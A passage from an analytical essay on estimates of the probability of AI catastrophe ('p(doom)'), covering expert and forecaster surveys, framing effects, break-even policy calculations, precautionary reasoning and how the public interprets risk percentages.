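Surveys reach many more people than tournaments do, but respondents spend far less time on each answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Campaigners often cite its finding that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, is one example. The survey question assumed that AI able to outperform people at every task had already arrived, and its wording also covers disasters short of extinction.

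To address this ambiguity, the survey included a more specific question, in three versions for different respondents. In the first, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. In the second, they estimated the probability that this happens because people can't control advanced AI. The median was 10%, although this outcome can't be more likely than the first, which includes it. The third version limited the first question to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%. The respondents evidently had a rough feeling of concern, and naming a cause was enough to double the median.

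Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise this survey for non-response bias, since the researchers who answer may differ from those who don't. They think policymakers should ignore aggregate numbers from surveys like this. That goes a bit too far, because the survey is decent evidence that concern isn't confined to a small fringe, even though it is poor evidence that the risk is 5%.

Selection matters much more in surveys of people who work on the danger, because hardly anyone who thought the risk was one in a million would choose this career. In February 2026, 59 people attending a conference for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment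 quite likely, and added that such a future need not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or the worried may be self-selected, having learned the arguments because they were already concerned. A survey taken at a single time can't show which explanation is right, and only the first would be a reason to trust the worried more.

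Metaculus draws on a broader public. In March 2026, its users' mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first released in 2025 and later updated. The AI figure matches the tournament experts' median from 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Splitting the question this way is an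 improvement, because readers can see which figure applies to the rate of progress they think likely, without having to guess how fast the experts expected AI to improve.

Even careful organisers can misreport what their respondents said. In the panel's first report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented some answers as ordinary probabilities, although they came from a question about how the panel would later judge events. The institute corrected the mistake after readers complained, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

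### "2%" or "1 in 30 million"

A test run alongside the 2022 tournament provides striking evidence against taking these numbers at face value. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X" and gave them examples of probabilities, including the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

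titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain person to stay near whatever number comes to mind first. "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind, and percentages bring to mind everyday chances between 1% and 99%. The test changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so it can't show which of them made the difference. It also can't show which answer is closer to the truth. It does show that most of these respondents had no settled estimate to report.

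An employee of the institute thought experts would be less easily swayed than the public, because most had formed a view beforehand and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems plausible, since the tournament also asked for percentages and the median superforecaster still gave 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction by 2030. But an expert could be ten times less suggestible than the public, on a logarithmic scale, and still change an estimate by a factor of four. Until somebody runs the test on experts, a fourfold difference between two of their estimates may mean very little.

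### Too high, too low, or neither

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that the estimates are probably too high. In their view, people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who share that belief. They also think, as Yudkowsky does, that p(doom) has become a badge of identity within AI safety. They add that many forecasters are effective altruists, who worry about existential risk more than most people do.

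The last point fits the tournament's experts better than its superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This is some reason to discount the experts' 3%, but it can't explain why superforecasters would have exaggerated.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring rules reward high answers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does best to answer near the top of the plausible range. This incentive is real, but it isn't a bias. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, their best answer under the rule is the average, 0.505%, which is also the correct probability given those beliefs. If they faced many similar risks, about 0.5% of them would happen.

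A more convincing source of inflation is what titotal calls humility bias. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked how likely Yellowstone is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, roughly 700 times lower. People can know little about a subject and still be justified in saying that something is very unlikely.

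Other errors push estimates down. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid information that would frighten them. The multiple-stage fallacy, Harms's complaint about the 2.6% estimate, also lowers estimates. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). Silver later accepted that the estimate was much too low. A candidate who gets through the early stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the later ones should rise.

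Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people might also underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive and leave them out. They say that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify doing so, but this gives no reason to think the true figure is low. They also claim that restricting AI development would increase the risk. One of their readers replied that nobody can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

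### Deciding with a wide range

A very uncertain estimate can still settle a decision if every value in its range supports the same choice. After making their forecasts, for example, the tournament's participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among threats to humanity. Superforecasters and experts differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction from AI, but both groups gave AI the largest share of the money and the time. Presumably they thought AI was getting too little attention, whichever estimate was right.

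Agreement broke down over how to divide $50 billion in a world that currently spends nothing on preventing catastrophes. In their answers to that question in the same final survey, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. A wide range of probabilities is often good enough for choosing where the next dollar goes, but less useful for dividing the whole budget.

Richard Chappell's argument for research and precautions, which also appeared as *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, relies on the same feature, since it requires only that the risk reach some minimum. But a range of estimates meets that requirement only if the whole range is above the minimum. If the minimum were 1%, the middle half of the estimates from the tournament's AI experts, which ran from 0.25% to 12%, would fall on both sides of it, and most of the superforecasters' estimates would fall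 below it.

### Which figures claim too much

Some of the apparent precision comes from arithmetic. The 2.13% figure is a median across 88 people, not any particular person's estimate. Similarly, a chart that Scribner reproduces, from a survey of 272 experts, puts the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. The decimal is accurate as a summary of the experts' answers but provides almost no information about AI. These figures become falsely precise when somebody quotes them as the size of the risk. They can also seem better supported than they are when they reappear elsewhere. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a scenario with inputs chosen to produce the superforecasters' 0.38%. The paper discloses this and calls its numbers rough guesses, but a careless reader could mistake the match for independent confirmation.

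Extreme estimates are a more serious problem, even when they look like round numbers. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves humanity one chance in 10,000. Suppose he allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning contains a mistake, and an even chance of survival if it does:

P(catastrophe) ≤ 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995

That already makes survival 50 times as likely as he says. Vasco Grilo's one in ten million has the same weakness. If he allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong, and a 1% risk of extinction if it is, his total would be at least one in 10,000, a thousand times his estimate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, thinks this kind of doubt is often the largest factor in estimating a small and poorly understood risk. With no past cases and no theory to go on, it is hard to see how anybody could justify being as sure as Yampolskiy or Grilo.

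A range can also be falsely precise. Toby Ord's range for AI is roughly 3% to 30%, so the top is ten times the bottom. Among the tournament's AI experts, the top of even the middle half of answers was 48 times the bottom. The experts were estimating extinction, a narrower event than Ord's, but his range still looks too narrow.

Hinton's 10% to 20% and Paul Christiano's rough 10% for the next year are imprecise estimates, and both men present them that way, so they aren't falsely precise. They could still be badly wrong, and a sceptic can fairly ask Christiano why he rules out 1%, but the problem would then be his reasons rather than the number of digits. The exact-looking percentages in Christiano's 2023 list aren't falsely precise either, as long as anyone who repeats them also repeats his warning about how rough they are.

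The best-supported forecasts in this area concern smaller events, which forecasters can compare with industrial accidents and cyberattacks. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI causes an incident by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups thought that such an incident, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

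## How likely a catastrophe must be before action is justified

A government deciding whether to act on the risk of AI catastrophe usually needs to know only whether the probability is high enough to justify a particular policy. That depends on the policy's drawbacks and how much of the risk it removes. A rule that companies must report accidents could be worth having at a probability far too low to justify a worldwide halt to AI development. Advocates who claim only that catastrophe is possible therefore have to explain how that claim justifies a policy with serious drawbacks.

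### The break-even probability

The usual way to weigh a policy against a risk is by expected cost, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the policy, r the share of that risk the policy removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the policy. The policy is worth adopting if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and a policy would remove 1% of the risk. If p is 10%, the policy saves eight million lives in expectation:

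0.10 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

The policy may also cause deaths, for instance by delaying new medicines or using money that could have paid for hospitals. The table shows whether the policy is worth adopting for three different numbers of deaths.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | If it costs 5,000 lives | If it costs 100,000 lives | If it costs 1 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
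| 10% | 8,000,000 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 1% | 800,000 | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | Adopt | Reject | Reject |

Rearranging the formula gives the break-even probability, above which the policy is worth its cost. For a cost of 100,000 lives it is:

p = C / (r × L) = 100,000 / 80,000,000 = 0.125%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether it matters if policymakers believe the risk is 1% when it is really 0.01%, since both sound low. They answer that it depends on what the policymakers do with the number, and the table supports this. If a policy causes 100,000 deaths, the break-even probability falls between the two estimates, so the policy is justified at 1% but not at 0.01%. The disagreement doesn't affect the decision if the policy causes 5,000 deaths, because it is then justified at both probabilities,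 or if it causes a million, because it is then justified at neither.

If an advocate says only that p is above zero, the expected number of lives saved could be anything from almost none to 80 million, so nobody can tell whether losing 100,000 lives would be justified. If "above zero" were enough to justify that loss, it would also justify losing a billion lives, whether to prevent this disaster or any other that anyone can imagine.

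r is also easy to misjudge. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers gives the example of people who are sure they would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth. They might put the probability of extinction near zero and conclude that nobody needs to prepare a deflection, although the probability is low only because they would deflect the asteroid. So p has to be the probability of catastrophe without the policy. The reader doubts that this makes sense for AI, because companies already try to control their systems in order to sell them, and concludes that probabilities are useless here. That conclusion goes too far, because a government can compare the probability of catastrophe under two policies without imagining a world in which nobody tries to make AI safe.

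### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The calculation above counts only people alive today. Some people also count everyone who would otherwise be born in the future. If that makes the loss a thousand times larger, the break-even probability falls to about one in 800,000. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies the policy, whatever it costs.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything a believer gives up on earth. They think the idea has "taken a powerful hold" of people who work on AI safety and convinces some of them that preventing extinction should be society's top priority.

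The same problem arises when the stakes are finite but enormous, as Yudkowsky showed in *Pascal’s Mugging*. A short description can name a huge number. In the notation he uses, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes. A stranger who threatens to kill 3^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars is almost certainly lying. But the number of lives threatened can grow much faster than the threat's probability falls, so a person who multiplies the two will pay. Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue, *Pascal’s mugging* (2009), in which the mugger first offers Pascal money and then, when Pascal doubts the offer, reminds him that he is committed to maximising expected utility.

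It is surprisingly hard to write a rule that keeps tiny chances of enormous outcomes from dictating decisions. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has an unattractive implication. A "reckless" theory ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast but finite lifespan, with immediate death otherwise, above a certain hundred more years of life. A "timid" theory implies passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory can avoid both only by giving up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

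Most prominent advocates can reply that the Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to them, because they don't think the probability is tiny. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and in 2023 Christiano put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%. People don't call it a mugging when an engineer warns that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing this year. This is a good reply, but it relies on a claim about likelihood, so an advocate who uses it is no longer arguing from possibility alone. They owe the listener some reason to think the probability of catastrophe is closer to the bridge's 1% than to the tiny probability in Pascal's mugging. That reason has to support some minimum probability, even if it doesn't include a percentage. Chappell's argument, for example, uses a 1% chance of superintelligence as its minimum.

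A high probability of catastrophe doesn't fully answer the comparison with Pascal's wager, because a given action may still have little chance of preventing the catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 20% likely may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it by donating or writing to a politician. A government or a large company can change the odds far more, so the comparison is weaker for a treaty than for a personal sacrifice.

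### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) studied what can be done about nanotechnology when nobody has meaningful probabilities. Critics feared that self-replicating machines might replace the human race, while supporters hoped nanotechnology would cure major diseases. Both groups relied on what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments. In the negative version, A can lead to B, B should not happen, and therefore nobody should do A.

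Hansson accepts some arguments of this kind. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. He should listen, even though there is no reason to believe it is. He loses nothing by putting the pistol down, so under the break-even formula almost any probability that it is loaded is enough. A ban on research into drug-carrying nanodevices could lose a great deal. The devices might turn out to be poisonous after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than any existing treatment.

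The main weakness of these arguments is that people can invent an unlimited number of them. Almost any action could set off a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson worries that people will consider only the possibilities somebody has already mentioned, or pick the ones that support what they already believe. He proposes two tests to prevent this.

The test of alternative effects is whether A could just as plausibly lead to something good that matters at least as much. Superintelligence might cause human extinction, but it might also prevent extinction by stopping an engineered pandemic. If nobody can tell which is more plausible, the possibility of extinction is no longer a reason to stop. Hansson adds in a note that if the two outcomes are equally important, the original argument fails, but this doesn't show that A should go ahead. An advocate can argue that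 the bad outcome is more plausible, for instance because developers don't know how to give an AI system the goals they intend, but that is again a claim about likelihood, though a rough one.

The test of alternative causes is whether something as bad could just as plausibly happen without A. The warning about AI does well on this test as a reason for everyone to stop, since nobody can lose control of a superintelligence that nobody has built. It does less well as a reason for one company or country to stop alone. If a rival would build the same system a few months later, the catastrophe is about as plausible either way. Advocates of a halt therefore have a reason to ask for an international agreement, and many of them do.

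Hansson mentions further signs that a possibility deserves attention, including novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems that are in balance. A takeover by superintelligence plausibly has all of these. The possibility of AI catastrophe is therefore more specific and more serious than most possibilities people could invent, which is a good reason to investigate it. But these signs don't establish how much to sacrifice to avoid it.

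### Precaution without probabilities

Bengio and others who decline to base their case on a probability often appeal to the precautionary principle, which covers several quite different rules. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild version. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures", but a measure still has to be worth its cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with the stronger version that a group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under that version, a threat of harm is itself a reason to take precautions, even if science hasn't fully established the causes.

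In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing" because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, all of which create some risk. A government that halts AI development, for example, might lose treatments that would have saved millions of people, or push the research into a country with weaker safeguards, so the strong principle would also forbid the halt.

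In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. For irreversible harm, he recommends buying an "option" to prevent the harm later. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he compares this to buying land with gold under it when mining is too expensive to be worthwhile. The owner pays for the right to mine if costs fall. For AI, the equivalent would be to pay now for the laws, monitoring and technical means to stop development quickly, without stopping it yet. This looks worthwhile to people with very different estimates of the probability of catastrophe, provided that they would be warned in time to use the option.

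The most ambitious attempt to do without probabilities is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an illustration by philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B seems the sensible choice. If you knew that option A had a 99.99999% chance of paying the $100, you might well choose A.

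Gardiner, writing in 2006, recommended maximin only under conditions he took from the philosopher John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that "only credible threats are considered".

The lack of reliable probabilities is easy to show for AI. Sunstein gives "at most 99% and at least 1%" as an example of a range so wide that it is close to complete uncertainty, and Hinton happened to give the same bounds on CBS. Extinction is obviously unacceptable. It is harder to show that people would care little about the gains they gave up. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst outcomes from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety, and few people with an incurable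 disease would say that they care little about a cure. An advocate could answer that a temporary halt only postpones the gains. This partly meets the objection, but people who die during the halt would never receive those gains.

Choosing by maximin also means ignoring how bad the worst outcome is in absolute terms. Sunstein imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a loss of $10 million. If the probabilities are unknown, a country following maximin would ban the technology, although it might barely notice the loss. Maximin also gives no guidance if the cautious option could end just as badly. Countries might go to war to enforce a halt, or a pandemic might kill everyone because nobody had built the AI that could have stopped it. If extinction is the worst outcome of both options, the only way to choose between them is to ask which is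 more likely to lead to it.

Some economists reject the approach because they think it requires infinite risk aversion. Sunstein disagrees because the objection applies only when people can assign probabilities. Milton Friedman thought they always can, because their choices reveal how likely they think things are. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, and that this doesn't make the dogs' probabilities well founded. He thinks there is no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

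But he also thinks complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk is between 1% and 5%, even if they can say nothing more, and compare that whole range with the break-even probability. Even Hinton's range of 1% to 99% is enough to decide the example above, because the policy was worth 100,000 lives at any probability over 0.125%. That decision depends on whether Hinton has good grounds for the 1% lower bound.

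Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible also needs a minimum likelihood. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle, finds that scholars who disagree about nearly every other part of the principle accept that precaution requires a realistic possibility, not "a far-fetched fantasy". Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged it very improbable. Precautionary rules let people act without a precise probability, but the defensible ones still require some view about how likely the harm is.

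### Cheap measures and a halt

The minimum varies enormously with the policy. Suppose a government would spend $10 million to save one life, so that a research programme costing $100 million is equivalent to ten lives. If the programme removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability is:

p = 10 / (0.0001 × 8,000,000,000) ≈ 0.00125%

The threshold for justifying the programme is one in 80,000. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave median probabilities of extinction by 2100 far above this, so the case for the programme depends on whether the research would do any good, not on which group was right.

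A halt is harder to justify. Suppose it lasts ten years, removes half the risk, and delays medical advances that would have saved four million lives a year:

p = 40,000,000 / (0.5 × 8,000,000,000) = 1%

Now the tournament matters, because the experts' median of 3% is above the threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it. Someone who thinks the medical benefits would be ten times smaller would support the halt on either figure. Much of the argument about a halt is about C.

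The rest of it is about r, which can be negative. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the halt holds and removes half the risk, but a 40% chance that it collapses into a secret race and raises the risk by a fifth:

r = 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.22

The break-even probability then rises from 1% to about 2.3%. If the halt were even more likely to increase the risk, r could fall below zero, in which case no p(doom) would justify the halt and a higher p(doom) would be a stronger reason to oppose it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, that is a much better argument against a halt than the unreliability of the probabilities.

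They still want governments to act, and recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Better computer security would be an obvious candidate, because it keeps out ordinary criminals as well as a rogue AI system. One of their readers accepts this but asks whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

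Both requirements sound reasonable, and many policies would meet them, but a policy can meet both and still do too little. If the risk is 10%, a policy that removes 1% of that risk saves eight million lives in expectation and leaves 792 million expected deaths. It helps at either end of the range but is far from adequate at the high end. Taken strictly, Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement also rules out anything that works like insurance. Fire insurance is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible, and people buy it because they aren't sure the risk is negligible.

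Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a householder spends their own money, whereas a government that restricts AI takes away other people's freedom. They point out that restrictions may burden some people more than others, such as those who rely on AI models that anyone can download. This is a strong reason to start with measures that impose small burdens and are easy to undo. But it doesn't justify requiring certainty before acting, because a government that refuses to act also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

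### Making companies show that the risk is low

Some advocates would shift the burden of proof to the companies and require them to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Stuart Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". A developer would then have to show that its system stays below those levels. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he bases a limit for extinction risk on the one for nuclear power. He argues that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

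Those multiples imply a current risk of about 0.1% a year, which is modest by the standards of people who worry about AI:

100,000 × (1 / 100,000,000) = 0.001

Hardly any published estimate would meet Russell's limit. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, which is still more than ten times too high when spread over those years. Vasco Grilo's guess of one in ten million over ten years equals one in 100 million a year, which meets only the looser end of Russell's range. Under this limit, even a hundred-thousandfold disagreement about the probability barely affects the decision.

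Max Tegmark and three of his students similarly want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who later said he had approved the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, after putting the odds that it would ignite the atmosphere at slightly less than one in three million. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said of the companies. He thinks a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

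In Compton's case, physicists could calculate how a nuclear reaction loses heat, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how a superintelligence would behave. A company that announced a one-in-100-million risk would also be claiming that a disastrous mistake in its own reasoning was even less likely. Agreement between companies would provide little reassurance, because they share many assumptions and all want permission to continue. With present knowledge, no developer could honestly claim to meet Russell's limit, so adopting it would amount to a ban on superintelligence until somebody finds a much better way to establish safety.

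Russell might be content with that, but a fixed limit, unlike the break-even calculation, leaves out what people lose by waiting. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-100-million annual risk of extinction is equivalent to 80 expected deaths a year. Someone who thinks superintelligence would save a million lives a year will find it strange to forgo them because the risk is equivalent to 81 deaths, just over the limit. Supporters of the limit can reply that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because nobody is left to recover, and that the benefits are as speculative as the danger. A limit is much easier to defend for smaller harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, because a regulator could count how often they happen and check a company's estimate against the count.

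## What audiences understand by a percentage and by "could"

Most people learn about the risk of AI catastrophe from a headline or a social media post and, unlike a regulator who receives a company's risk estimate, have nobody to ask how it was reached. The case for giving them a number therefore depends on what they take it to mean. An experiment could test this by warning one group that AI "could" kill everyone and another that there is a 10% chance of it, then comparing the groups' beliefs, trust in the speaker and support for action. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The available evidence comes from experiments that varied other features of AI warnings, and from experiments on numbers and words in other subjects.

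### Experiments on AI warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rise was 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing multiple hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction makes people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

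Their main question shows how hard it is to measure what people understand by "could". The researchers asked participants how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Someone who is sure that AI could kill everyone and equally sure that it won't has no good way to answer. The researchers noticed that the question mixed different things, and later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Participants rated existential catastrophe as less likely than the present harms, but about equal in impact.

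In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, reports giving 1,200 Americans a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised the share who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9% and increased support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development the most, although readers found it less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. That support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because it persuaded them that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles were too small to be reliable.

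This gives some support to advocates such as Nate Soares who would rather discuss causes and remedies than probabilities. But one commenter pointed out that each tone was represented by only one article, so some other feature of the writing could explain the results. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, the closest anyone has come to comparing numbers with another kind of message. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some read about one victim and others read statistics on the scale of the problem. Both increased concern, but the story increased it more, and participants found it more vivid. The statistics described how widespread a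 harm is, so the result doesn't show how people respond to a probability, though it suggests that a bare "10%" is a weak way to frighten anyone. The most compelling story was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. No such attack had happened, so a possibility can be vivid if someone describes it in enough detail.

Kestin and Soares (2026) did ask for probabilities in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, a fairly small increase after an hour. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered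 it. The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

The answers from before the talk are more informative. Of these people, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. At least 36% of the audience therefore accepted the statement while giving a lower estimate. Even in this worried audience, people with very different estimates agreed with a statement that gave no probability.

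### When 10% is "unlikely"

A large body of research supports Hickman's point that people interpret words such as "unlikely" differently, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). The psychologist David Budescu studied this using the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose published key defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, "unlikely" as at most 33%, and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. Budescu and his colleagues found that readers took the words to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they had the key. Readers understood the words better when the sentence itself gave the numbers beside them.

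If people read warnings about AI the same way, they will overestimate a risk that a speaker calls "very unlikely". An advocate who avoids numbers to sound moderate could therefore worry some listeners more than a figure of 2% would.

The climate panel's key also shows why advocates rarely translate their numbers into ordinary probability words. Hinton's 10% to 20% would become "unlikely". Kestin and Soares's survey similarly labelled 5% to 20% "unlikely" and 20% to 40% "possible but unlikely". "An AI takeover is unlikely" would be a fair translation of Hinton's estimate, but listeners would probably find it reassuring, and he means it as a warning. "AI could take over" avoids the false reassurance by leaving out the likelihood. "There is a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over" states the likelihood and still sounds alarming, which is a good argument for using the number.

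### Whether admitting uncertainty loses trust

Speakers might worry that a vague estimate makes them look incompetent. In their first experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text containing a figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. One group read only the figure, a second also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The number's average trust rating was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning.

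Across four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the verbal warning and did not measurably change with the range. A further test of a range, in a live article about unemployment on the BBC News website, found no loss of trust among the 1,531 readers who took part.

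This suggests that "10% to 20%" is a safer way to admit uncertainty than "it might be higher or lower". But readers also got less information from the verbal warning, because it gave no indication of how far off the figure might be. And because every version contained a number, the experiments don't show how people respond to a plain "could".

The bigger difference is that statisticians had measured unemployment, whereas a p(doom) is a judgement about the future. Evidence on forecasts is less encouraging. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after reading a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range than after reading a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies of environmental risks, between 25% and 49% of participants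 took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

In the unemployment experiments, people who saw a single number thought the figure was more certain than people who saw a range did. Adding "estimated" or "around" made no reliable difference, so most people probably read the "about 10%" in the headline on Christiano's interview as 10%.

People may not even notice how wide a range is. When the researchers halved or doubled the width, participants' sense of how uncertain the number was did not reliably change. Participants had no way of knowing what counts as a wide range for unemployment, and the public knows even less about what counts as wide for AI. Hinton's "wild guess" is blunter than anything in these experiments and may work better, provided that whoever quotes the number also quotes those words.

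### Optimistic at 15%, alarming at 10%

In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her p(doom) as 15% and presented this as optimistic. It is optimistic compared with Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% or the 25% median at the AI safety conference in February 2026, but it is three times the AI researchers' median of 5% and about 40 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. People who have never heard anyone else's p(doom) are likely to compare 15% with other dangers instead.

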